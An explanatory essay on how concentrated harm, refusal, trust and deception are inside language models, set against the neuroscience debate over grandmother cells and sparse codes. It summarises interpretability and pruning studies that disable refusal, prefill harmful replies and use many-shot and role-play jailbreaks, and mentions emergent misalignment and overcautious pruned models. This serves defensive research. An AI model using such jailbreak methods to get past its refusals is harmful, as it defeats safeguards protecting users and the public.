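# How localized safety-relevant concepts are inside language models, and how to measure sparseness

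## What it means for a concept to be carried by few or many components

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and interpretability research tries to explain its behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers have not settled how concentrated a concept is inside the network. Some trace a concept to a very small share of the model's parts, while others find it spread over thousands of them. The question matters most for safety-relevant concepts, such as harm, trust and deception, because a developer who wants to monitor or edit one of them has to know where to look and how much of the model to change.

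If a user asks a chat model to write a program that steals saved passwords, the model usually declines. It processes the request as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and some of its activity differs from what a request for a soup recipe would produce. How many parts of the model register the harm depends heavily on what one counts as a part and what one means by registering harm.

### The parts of a model

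Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design in terms of its residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

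Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads go first. A head takes in the residual streams of the current and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and writes a transformed mixture into the current one. In this way information about the word "steals" can reach the end of the request. Then comes the feed-forward block, or MLP, which contains the neurons. Neuron *u* multiplies the stream by its own input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which yields a single number, its activation *n*ᵤ. It then adds *n*ᵤ times a fixed output vector *w*ᵤ to the stream, so the block as a whole adds the sum of all the *n*ᵤ*w*ᵤ. (Llama models also multiply each activation by a second learned projection of the stream.)

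Heads and neurons both consist of weights, the individual numbers that training adjusts. A weight has the same value for every input, so it can't be active on some requests and inactive on others. Researchers can test its role only by changing it and observing the effect.

The remaining two kinds of component do not appear in the wiring diagram. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and researchers treat the stream's projection onto it as the strength of some concept. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that among 32,768 random directions in a space of that size, the largest cosine similarity between any two was 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A network could therefore hold many more concepts than it has dimensions,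 with slight interference between them. This idea is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo superposition by learning to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

| Component | Number in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 (32 per layer) |
| Neurons | 458,752 (14,336 per layer) |
| Weights | about 8 billion |
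| Directions in the residual stream | unlimited; at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular at any layer |
| SAE features | 32,768 or 131,072 per site in *Llama Scope* |

Because these totals are so far apart, "few" can mean a small share without meaning a small number. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced several models' ability to produce harmful text by setting roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of their weights to zero. In a model with 8 billion weights, that tiny share is still 40,000 to 80,000 weights, many times the number of attention heads.

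The choice of component can change the count even when the behaviour stays the same. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 neurons accounted for nearly the whole effect, counting a neuron separately at each token position. When they instead counted coordinates of the MLP's output, they needed about a hundred times as many. That output is only one step later in the same calculation, so the difference surely comes from the choice of component rather than from a change in how widely the grammatical information is spread.

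They hypothesize that this happens because neurons form a privileged basis. Ferrando and colleagues argue that in a purely linear network, one could rotate all the activations of one layer and undo the rotation in the next without changing the output, so no single coordinate has special standing. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately prevents this. It therefore favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training, while nothing comparable favors aligning them with individual coordinates of the output.

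SAE features bring a different difficulty. The number of features that carry a concept depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides concepts, and the researcher picks the dictionary's size. In the larger dictionary for one layer, He and colleagues found a feature that was active only on text about Brexit. The closest match in the smaller dictionary was a general feature for historical movements.

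### Local, sparse, dense and distributed codes

The vocabulary for these patterns comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long argued over whether single brain cells represent single things. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) classifies codes by the fraction of units active at once. In a local code, each concept activates one unit, or a small dedicated group, that represents nothing else. In a sparse code, a small fraction of the units is active. In a dense code, a large fraction is active, up to about half, because above half one can swap the labels "active" and "inactive" without losing information.

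A hundred on-off units can represent only a hundred items in a local code, which uses one unit per item. If exactly five units are active for each item, the same hundred can represent about 75 million. A fully dense code has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns available, but reading it requires looking at all the units, and two superimposed patterns are hard to separate. Local codes are easy to read and keep memories from interfering, but learning about one item does not carry over to similar ones.

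A code is "distributed" when several or many units must be read together to tell which concept is present. A distributed code can be sparse or dense. *Cortical coding* (Rolls, 2017) uses "sparse distributed" for a code in which a small proportion of units is active and the information lies in their joint pattern.

A toy network of four units makes these terms concrete. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

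| | Malware request | Hate-speech request | Recipe request | Poem request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column shows population sparseness, which is how unevenly activity is spread over the units for one input. The malware request turns on all four units, while the recipe request turns on only one. Each row shows lifetime sparseness, which is how unevenly one unit's activity is spread over many inputs. Unit C is on for one of the four inputs, while unit B is on for all of them.

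A unit can be highly selective for a concept whose code is not local. A researcher who recorded only unit C would report a highly selective "malware cell", but malware is the only input in the table that activates every unit, so its code is not at all local. No unit responds only to hate speech. Identifying it requires knowing that A is on and C is off, so its code is distributed.

Averaged over the whole table, both readings give 9/16, the share of entries that are 1. Foldiak and Endres point out that the two averages always match for on-off units but can differ for units with graded responses, which is what brain cells and most artificial neurons have. In *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) recorded 46 cells in the auditory cortex of mice during 519 natural mouse calls. On an index running from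 0 (dense) to 1 (sparse), the median lifetime sparseness was 0.43 and the median population sparseness was 0.63. The cells came from six animals and the researchers kept only those that responded to sound, so neither figure describes a whole auditory cortex. But both figures came from the same recordings, so a report of "the sparseness" that didn't name the measure could have meant either one.

### Active, readable, depended on

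The number of components that carry harm can mean at least three things: how many units are active, how many are enough to read the concept, or how many the behaviour depends on. Papers on localization often switch between these meanings, and the toy network shows why that is a mistake.

All four units are active on the malware request, but four overstates how many represent harm, because B is active on every request and may represent only the presence of English text. Excluding units that are also active on the recipe request leaves three. If we also require a unit to be active on both harmful requests and inactive on both harmless ones, only A and D remain. Experiments on real models usually rely on such contrasts because raw activity reflects everything else in the sentence as well as the concept of interest.

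One unit is enough to read the concept. Someone who could see only A, or only D, would sort all four requests correctly.

The table doesn't show what the behaviour depends on, because it doesn't show how the units connect to the output. Suppose the network refuses whenever A or D is on. Removing only A changes nothing because D still triggers refusal, and vice versa. A researcher who removed units one at a time would conclude that refusal depends on none of them, even though removing both A and D would stop it.

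Now suppose the network refuses only when A and B are both on. Removing B ends all refusals, although B carries no information about harm. D still tracks harm perfectly but has no effect on what the network does. The activity in the table is the same under both wirings, so we cannot tell them apart by recording activity.

Real measurements have the same problem. The autoencoders in He et al. describe the activity at a token with about 50 active features. That number is a training setting shared by both dictionary sizes, so the active share is about 0.15% in the small dictionary and 0.04% in the large one. An older type of autoencoder, trained on the same layers, used around 150 features. These counts give some indication of how compactly one can describe a model's activity, but they are poor evidence of how many things the model represents at once.

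The standard tool for the second question is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a concept from a model's activations. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which is also all we could say of unit D. A linear probe also returns one direction, and the count again depends on the type of component. The direction is a single component if we count directions, but it may put some weight on every coordinate of the stream.

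To answer the third question, researchers intervene on the model, most often by ablation, which means setting a component to zero or to its average. They can ablate a set of components and see whether the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. Arora and colleagues required their 200 or so neurons to do well on both tests. Orgad and colleagues say that their weights pass only the first, because a model that keeps those weights and loses all the others collapses. The weights are therefore necessary for harmful output but are not the whole mechanism.

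The few components that carry a concept can also be far apart. The same team traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, but found that generating harmful text relied on weights across a much broader range of layers.

### What experiments mean by harm, trust and deception

Experiments measure harm indirectly, through particular sets of prompts and scoring methods. Orgad and colleagues located their weights with AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and tested the result on five categories from a second collection, HEx-PHI: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with a classifier called StrongREJECT. A reply scores high only if it complies and contains specific, relevant help, so a model that agrees to help but then rambles is rated nearly harmless.

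That score concerns the production of harmful text, but two other abilities often go by the same name. A model recognizes harm if its activations, or its answers to a direct question, separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It refuses if it declines to comply. One might expect all three abilities to use the same mechanisms, and for several years much of the research treated refusal as a proxy for recognition.

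The way researchers select prompts can make harm and refusal look like a single concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) scored refusal by the log-odds that a reply begins the way refusals typically do. They used the score to drop harmful prompts that the model was likely to accept and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse. This filter makes sense for studying refusal, but harm and refusal then coincide on every remaining prompt, so a component that tracks one will seem to track the other.

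Such a filter discards the informative prompts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and compared activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the full prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

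The researchers acknowledge that the grouping could also be explained by the model misjudging the odd cases, so they added a causal test. They took harmless requests, appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though either push could make the model refuse a harmless request when the question wasn't added. *HARC* (2026) also starts from the finding that the two directions are separable, and proposes a training method that couples them.

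Orgad and colleagues found a similar division in the weights. They searched separately for the weights responsible for producing harmful text, refusing, detecting that a request is harmful, and explaining why it is harmful. The four sets barely overlapped. Models that had lost much of their capacity to write harmful text could still recognize and explain harm.

The two projects reached different results on whether harm is one concept or several. Orgad and colleagues found that weights identified with malware prompts also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction may vary between risk categories. These results may be compatible, because the first concerns writing harmful text and the second recognizing it.

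Trust has a looser definition. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) derives concept vectors from short stories, including one for a character, Katherine, trusting another, Alice, and one for the reverse. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) takes narratives labelled high or low in trustworthiness, compares each attention head's average activation between the two groups, and trains probes on the difference. Trust is a relation between two characters in the first paper and a quality of a narrative in the second. Neither is the same as a model's reliance on what its user tells it, which may be what a safety team cares about most.

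Deception is the hardest of the three to define, because a model can make a false statement out of ignorance, such as naming the wrong capital of Australia, without deceiving anyone. As a working definition, an output is deceptive if it leads a reader towards a belief that the model's own activations, or its answers in other settings, indicate is false. Researchers often study instructed lying instead. The model answers the same factual questions once truthfully and once falsely, so that its knowledge stays fixed while its honesty varies. But lying on request may also involve components for following instructions or playing a role, and a comparison of the two conditions will pick those up as well.

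### Three views

One view is that a very small set of neurons or weights is responsible for safety-relevant behaviour, and Orgad and colleagues' pruning results are recent evidence for it. A second view, which Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal made prominent, is that a concept is a single direction in the residual stream, with small contributions from many neurons. A third view, which researchers have proposed particularly for deception, is that a concept takes different forms across many directions and no single direction is enough. The first two views can both be true of the same model because the first counts weights and the second counts directions.

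## The dispute in neuroscience over local and distributed codes

In 1967 the neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that certain cells high in the brain's visual hierarchy, which he called gnostic units, each stand for one familiar thing, such as a particular face. According to *Grandmother cells* (2016), Jerome Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" two years later for a cell that would fire when you saw your grandmother and at no other time. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, groups these proposals with William James's "pontifical" cells and Horace Barlow's "cardinal" cells. Barlow's version was milder, since he expected a small proportion of high-level cells to be active at once rather than a single cell.

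Most neuroscientists came to prefer distributed codes, partly because a local code can represent no more things than it has cells. A brain has to represent new scenes, and it could not reserve a cell for each one in advance.

Local codes also look fragile. In a 1981 model of reading by James McClelland and David Rumelhart, each word has one unit, so if you delete the unit for "time", the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word. In a code that spreads each word over many units, losing one unit should damage many words only slightly. Defenders of local codes usually answer that the brain keeps several copies of each dedicated cell.

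Another argument for distributed codes is that they generalize easily, because similar things have overlapping patterns. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), give the example of a slice of toast someone ate at breakfast. The person had never seen that slice before, so recognizing it must depend on experience with other toast.

The physicists Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006), accept the capacity argument for perceiving a stimulus but not for storing a memory. Their example is a network of 1,000 input units, 50 of which are on for any given person. A memory cell for one person has input weights that match that person's 50 units. A stranger's pattern shares only two or three of those units by chance, while a glimpse that reveals a quarter of the right person's features turns on 12 or 13. If the cell's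 firing threshold is between those numbers, it fires for the right person even on partial information and almost never for anyone else. The network stores each new person in an unused cell, which leaves old memories intact.

In this design the input is distributed and the memory is local, so finding cells with a distributed code doesn't rule out grandmother cells elsewhere in the same system.

### Cells that responded to one person

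Recordings from patients with epilepsy revived the dispute. To find where the seizures started, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used those electrodes to record from individual cells in eight patients.

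Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and landmarks. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person, animal, object or landmark whose picture had produced a response. They counted a response only if firing rose more than five standard deviations above baseline.

They recorded 993 units, each either one cell or a few that the electrode cannot separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a responsive unit reacted to 2.8% of the pictures on average. For 51 units, the response held across different views of the same person or thing.

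One unit in the hippocampus fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and to almost none of the others in a set of 87 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman. A photograph and a written name share no visual features that could explain why the unit responded to both. In all, eight units responded selectively to a person and to that person's written name.

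My favourite of these cases involves a mistake.

 

One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The unit's activity matched what the patient believed the building was.

Even so, Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The speed of the discovery was also evidence against grandmother cells, because if a cell responds to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, a set of about 90 pictures is very unlikely to include that thing. The Aniston unit later turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series, so it may have stood for the series, or for a memory of watching it, rather than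 for Aniston.

### Bowers's defence and the problem of the tulip

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks critics of the grandmother cell hypothesis have been attacking a theory nobody holds. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he says the hypothesis covers only familiar categories, such as well-known people, words and kinds of object. Under this hypothesis, a cell responds most strongly to one category, and recognition occurs when its firing passes a threshold. The cell may also respond weakly to similar categories, so a weak response to a second face doesn't count against the hypothesis.

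In a 2017 experiment, Chang and Tsao found that about 200 cells in monkeys jointly coded human faces, with each cell tracking one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space". Bowers makes the same point in reply, arguing that the monkeys did not know those people, so the local theory made no prediction about them. That seems fair, although it leaves a distributed code to explain how unfamiliar faces are recognized.

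Plaut and McClelland doubt that highly selective cells are good evidence for the theory. They cite a study by Young and Yamane in which one of 850 temporal-lobe cells responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. A defender of local codes can say that the other 849 cells stand for faces outside the set, but the selective cell might also have responded to such faces, and then it would not be a grandmother cell.

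Their deeper objection is that the theory never specifies what counts as one thing. Nobody has a cell reserved for one particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. A cell could represent tulips in general, but it would respond to all tulips alike, and some differences between them matter in some contexts. If every remembered tulip had its own cell, recognizing a new tulip would draw on many of those cells together, so the knowledge would still be distributed.

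Bowers replied that a tulip needs its own cell only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell identifies it, and cells at lower levels of the visual system supply the detail. This answers the worry about running out of cells. But Bowers thereby concedes that a distributed pattern carries whatever makes one tulip look different from another, so the remaining dispute is whether there are dedicated cells at the top of the hierarchy. Researchers can test that, at least roughly, by estimating how many different things each cell responds to.

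### Estimating how selective the cells are

In this literature, a cell's sparsity is the share of all possible stimuli to which it responds. A strict grandmother cell in a brain that knows *U* things has a sparsity of 1/*U*.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used recordings from 1,425 units to estimate sparsity, the share of objects that a cell responds to. Assuming that all units had the same sparsity, they estimated it at between 0.2% and 1%, with a best estimate of 0.54% at the stricter of two response thresholds. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. Each object would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion cells in the region.

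Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 stimuli might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland point out that this is impossible, because if a cell with a sparsity of 0.2% responded to only one thing, the world would contain only 500 things.

One of Waydo and colleagues' own checks suggests that cells may not all share the same sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.54%, an average session should have produced about 16 responsive units, but the actual average was about 8. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9). Fewer cells than expected therefore produced most of the responses, as would happen if some cells were much less selective than others.

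In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) tested this directly with published counts from a 2008 study by Mormann and colleagues, who had shown patients an average of 97 pictures, six times each. Magyar and Collins needed only the number of pictures that evoked a response above threshold in each unit. They preferred this count to the Treves-Rolls index, which measures sparseness from firing rates, because they argue that the index can mostly reflect a cell's weak background activity.

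If a cell responds independently to each picture with probability *α*, its sparsity, then its number of responses to *S* pictures follows a binomial distribution. A model with several populations adds their distributions, each weighted by the population's share of the cells. The researchers fitted three versions of this model. The table compares the observed counts for the 1,194 hippocampal units with the counts each version implies, calculated here from the rounded published parameters.

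| Pictures evoking a response | Units observed | One population | One active, one silent | Two active populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 90 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 57 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | fewer than 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 or more | 8 | fewer than 1 | 2 | 8 |

If all units had the same sparsity of 0.26%, twice as many would respond exactly once as were observed, and almost none would respond four or more times. Adding a completely silent population greatly improves the fit, but the model still predicts too few units with one response and too many with two. The fit is good only when the second population is nearly silent rather than completely silent. The chi-squared misfit is about 510 for the first model, 20 for the second and 2.3 for the third; a good model would score in the low single digits.

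In the best version, a small population of cells responds to 2.6% of the pictures and all the other cells respond to about 0.1%. The abstract puts 7% of cells in the small population and 93% in the larger one, while the detailed results give 6% and 94%. A cell in the larger population would respond to an average of 0.1 pictures per session, so most of these cells show no response and their selectivity can be measured only by pooling many cells.

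The model also fits the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. It fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. Magyar and Collins do not claim that the two populations are different types of cell. A cell that almost never responds to celebrities might respond often to music, so the population it is assigned to would depend on what the experimenters chose to present.

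*Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (Magyar, 2015) then showed that the data do not require two populations. It models each cell's sparsity as a draw from a beta distribution, a continuous curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. The fitted curve is concentrated near zero and has a long tail, with about 5% of cells above a sparsity of 1%. It fits all four regions with one parameter fewer than the two-population model. In the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, both models fit, and the counts cannot distinguish them because nearly all the information about the most selective cells comes from how many responded once or never.

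The one-population, two-population and beta models all have an average sparsity near 0.26%, because the hippocampal units produced about 304 responses in roughly 116,000 unit-picture pairings. All three therefore imply that a typical picture activates about one unit in 400. They differ in how selective the typical cell is. In both of the models that fit the data, it is far more selective than the average.

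### From sparsity to concepts per cell

To find out whether a cell with a sparsity of 0.1% could be a grandmother cell, we need to know how many concepts the brain stores. Suppose that a cell takes part in representing *c* concepts out of a total of *T*, and that a picture activates *m* concepts at once. Each active concept has a *c*/*T* chance of being one of the cell's own. As long as *m* and *c* are small compared with *T*, this gives the relation that Magyar and Collins use:

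sparsity ≈ (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

They first correct the sparsity for units that contain more than one cell. About two-thirds of the units probably contained several cells, and a unit made of two highly selective cells responds about twice as often as either cell alone. Treating these multi-cell units as pairs lowers the larger population's sparsity to about 0.0006 and raises its share to 96%.

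If the brain stores a million concepts, the number of concepts active at once multiplied by the number of concepts per cell is 0.0006 × 1,000,000 = 600. A cell would take part in 600 concepts if only one were active at a time, or in 30 if 20 were active. For the code to be strictly local, with one concept per cell, a single picture would have to activate 600 concepts. A photograph of Aniston may well bring Kudrow and several episodes to mind, but 600 concepts seems like a lot, so even very selective cells need not form a local code.

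The figure of a million is illustrative rather than measured, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. With 30,000 objects, the top of Waydo and colleagues' range, the product is only 18. Magyar and Collins consider that range far too low. Adults know tens of thousands of words, people can remember thousands of pictures from a single day, and each memory of an event may count as a separate concept.

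Silent cells could lower these estimates. Electrodes detect only cells that fire, and the true number nearby may be ten times larger. If the undetected cells are very selective, the sparsity falls to 0.00006 and the product to 60 with a million concepts, or about 2 with 30,000. A product of 2 is close to what a local code would give. Collins and Jin had argued from the 2005 recordings that the most selective cells could each stand for a single category out of 100,000 or more. The data allow for this only if there are many very selective silent cells and people remember relatively few concepts.

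### Cell assemblies

A cell assembly is a set of cells that represents a concept by being active together. Magyar and Collins favour a version that the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren called a "chunk assembly". Its cells represent the concept as a group and do not individually stand for features of the object, such as the shape of a nose, as cells do in many distributed codes. Each cell also belongs to the groups for some other concepts.

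Two numbers describe such a code: how many cells are in each assembly, and how many assemblies each cell belongs to. If every cell belongs to just one assembly, the code is local but redundant. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, likewise treat the grandmother cell as the extreme case of a small assembly.

A rough calculation shows that the middle ground has much in common with a local code. Suppose that each cell belongs to 600 assemblies out of a million, that memberships are random, and that one concept is active at a time. Seeing one cell fire narrows the possibilities to 600. If a second cell also fires, the expected number of wrong candidates drops to about 0.36, and a third makes it negligible. The code is distributed, since no cell identifies the concept alone, but a few reliable cells are enough to identify it. The code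 would also tolerate damage well, because in a region of a billion cells an average assembly would have about 600,000 members and could lose a few without much effect.

It is less clear how cells join assemblies. Magyar notes that the beta distribution would result if new concepts tended to recruit cells that already represent many others. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* suggests that the state of the cells during learning matters. The study found signs of sparse coding only in the hippocampus, and only for items that people later remembered and that had raised the cells' firing when first shown.

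Newer recordings support the idea that several concepts can be active at once. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) studied 61 "concept neurons", cells that respond to a particular concept, while patients compared pictures. Of these, 33 also fired to a picture of something else, but only when the task required comparing it with the cell's own concept. The number of active concepts in the relation above therefore depends on what the person is thinking about as well as what is on the screen.

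Membership in neural assemblies is probably not random. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units while 25 patients viewed 100 images from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the activity could assign new images to the right category, so the assemblies for two animals must overlap more than those for an animal and a tool.

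*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports evidence for a more distributed code. It used a model to decode five visual categories from the firing of 721 hippocampal neurons in 24 people. An earlier version of the paper reports that only about 20% to 30% of the neurons contributed nothing to decoding a given category. This does not necessarily contradict the estimate that more than 90% of hippocampal cells are almost silent, because the two analyses count different things. A decoder can use small, unreliable differences in firing that would never pass a threshold of five standard deviations, and a cell has many more chances to respond to a broad category than to one celebrity.

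### What "local" and "distributed" can refer to

Much of the disagreement arose because researchers used the same words for different properties. Plaut and McClelland insist that a code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. For example, the 1981 reading model has units for letters and units for words. Its letter units are a local code for letters but a distributed code for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words.

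Plaut and McClelland also distinguish activity from knowledge. When the model is given "blur", the unit for "blue" also becomes partly active, so the activity is spread over several units. But the knowledge that "blue" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit. When Bowers says that a cell may respond to several things but "codes for" only one, they interpret this as a claim about knowledge. Recordings of activity cannot settle that claim, because localized and distributed knowledge can both produce distributed activity.

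Finally, they distinguish sparsity from what they call perplexity, the degree to which the things that activate a cell are unrelated. Cells in the rodent hippocampus can be very selective and still respond to unrelated places in two similar environments. The calculation that gives 600 concepts per cell doesn't measure how related those concepts are. They could all be memories of one television series, which would make the cell look much like a grandmother cell for the series, or they could be unrelated.

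## The view that a few neurons or weights carry harm and refusal

Several teams have concluded that harm or refusal depends on a very small part of a language model. Researchers can read every activation in a model and change any weight, so these teams tested directly which connections a behaviour depends on. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can record only a small sample of cells and can rarely switch off the ones they find.

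There is some reason to expect that a few neurons or weights carry harm and refusal. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Alignment training comes later and teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Li and Kim's (2024) Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis proposes that the safety part of this training amounts to a yes-or-no classification plus a way of refusing. A task that simple might need few components.

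Orgad and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, although their main result concerns a model's ability to write harmful text rather than its decision to refuse.

### How the pruning study chose its weights

The method gives each weight a score that estimates how much it helps the model produce a particular harmful reply. Let *L* be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply, so that *L* is high when the reply is unlikely. The score of a weight *W* is

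*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

where ∂*L*/∂*W*, the gradient, is the rate at which *L* changes as *W* increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so *L* changes by roughly −*I*. Suppose *W* is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02. The score is then −0.01, and zeroing the weight would raise *L* by about 0.01, which makes the reply about 1% less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the reply, and a positive score marks one that works against it.

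The researchers averaged these scores over 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, paired with harmful replies from the same model. Many weights with strongly negative scores also matter for ordinary text, so they scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions. This time they ignored the sign, because they wanted to keep any weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks. They removed the top weights for harmless tasks from the list of top weights for harmful replies, then set the weights that remained on the list to zero.

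Excluding weights that also matter for harmless tasks seems to have made the pruned set much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published settings start with the top 0.004% of weights for harmful replies and exclude any that are in the top 0.07% for harmless tasks. The final sets contained only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, so most of the Llama candidates apparently mattered for ordinary text too. The pruned weights, which matter for harmful replies and little else, may be a small part of all the weights that harmful replies depend on.

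### What pruning did

The researchers tested the pruned models under jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's refusals. In the hardest test, they disabled refusal and began the model's reply for it, as if it had already agreed to help. On the AdvBench prompts that they used to compare settings, the harmfulness score fell by 82% to 95% in three models, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points.

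The effect was smaller on HEx-PHI, the collection not used to choose the weights. In the hardest test, pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.67 to 0.35, while the pruned versions of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B scored 0.13 and 0.46. The pruned 32B model could therefore still write harmful text.

The effect of pruning also varied under other jailbreaks. When the team translated requests into other languages and added role-playing instructions, pruning cut the score by more than 99% in all three models. When they put hundreds of fabricated exchanges before the request, pruning cut the score by over 90% in the Qwen models but by only about 44% in Llama, from 0.43 to 0.24.

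A pruned model that could still refuse usually did, even when the researchers had written the opening of a harmful answer for it. When they disabled refusal, the model often produced incoherent or endlessly repeating text.

Pruning modestly reduced the models' performance on other tasks. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning benchmarks from 63% to 58%. Qwen2.5 14B lost about four points on each. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models had become overcautious.

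### Whether the weights are specific to harm

To test whether deleting any tens of thousands of weights would damage the model, the team deleted random sets of the same size, matched to the original set for the number of weights in each matrix and for how large those weights were. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed.

That control rules out the number and size of the deleted weights as the explanation, but it is easy to pass because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter. A harder test was to delete the weights ranked just below the chosen ones, which also reduced harmful output, but by less. In Llama the difference was modest, and deleting the lower-ranked weights did more damage to instruction following. The boundary of the set is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

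A tiny set of weights can also be critical without being specialized. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the "super weights" identified in earlier research wrecked five models' ability to predict ordinary text. So the small size of a critical set does little by itself to show that the set is specialized. The argument for specialization depends on what the model can still do after those weights are zeroed.

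Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method would isolate any ability, by applying it to factual knowledge with 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the ability to write harmful replies fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy, so the method did not isolate factual knowledge the way it had isolated harmful generation.

I think this control is informative but biased. The harmfulness score rewards specific information, so a model that has lost many facts should score lower whether or not the two abilities share weights. A comparison with an ability that needs few facts, such as writing in rhyme, would better test whether harm is unusual.

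The transfer between types of harm is harder to explain in other ways. The researchers chose weights using one category of harm and tested the effect of pruning them on another, after removing requests that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful output in almost all the others. The sets chosen for malware and for physical harm also shared many weights, while the sets for harmful categories shared almost none with the set for trivia.

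How far this sharing extends is less certain. An earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* said that the compression of harmful abilities into few weights explains emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves broadly. The current version instead reports that pruning the harmful-generation weights only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Pruning a separate small set, chosen from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, reduced it much more. After that pruning, models still learned the narrow bad behaviour but extended it less to other topics.

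### Alignment training makes the weights easier to separate

The same method works poorly on models without alignment training. When pruning was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five points, it cut harmful output by 92% in the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the version that had only been pretrained.

OLMo 3 is an open model family whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output that Orgad and colleagues achieved while trivia accuracy fell by at most ten points. For both columns, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply. They ran the second test only on versions trained to follow instructions.

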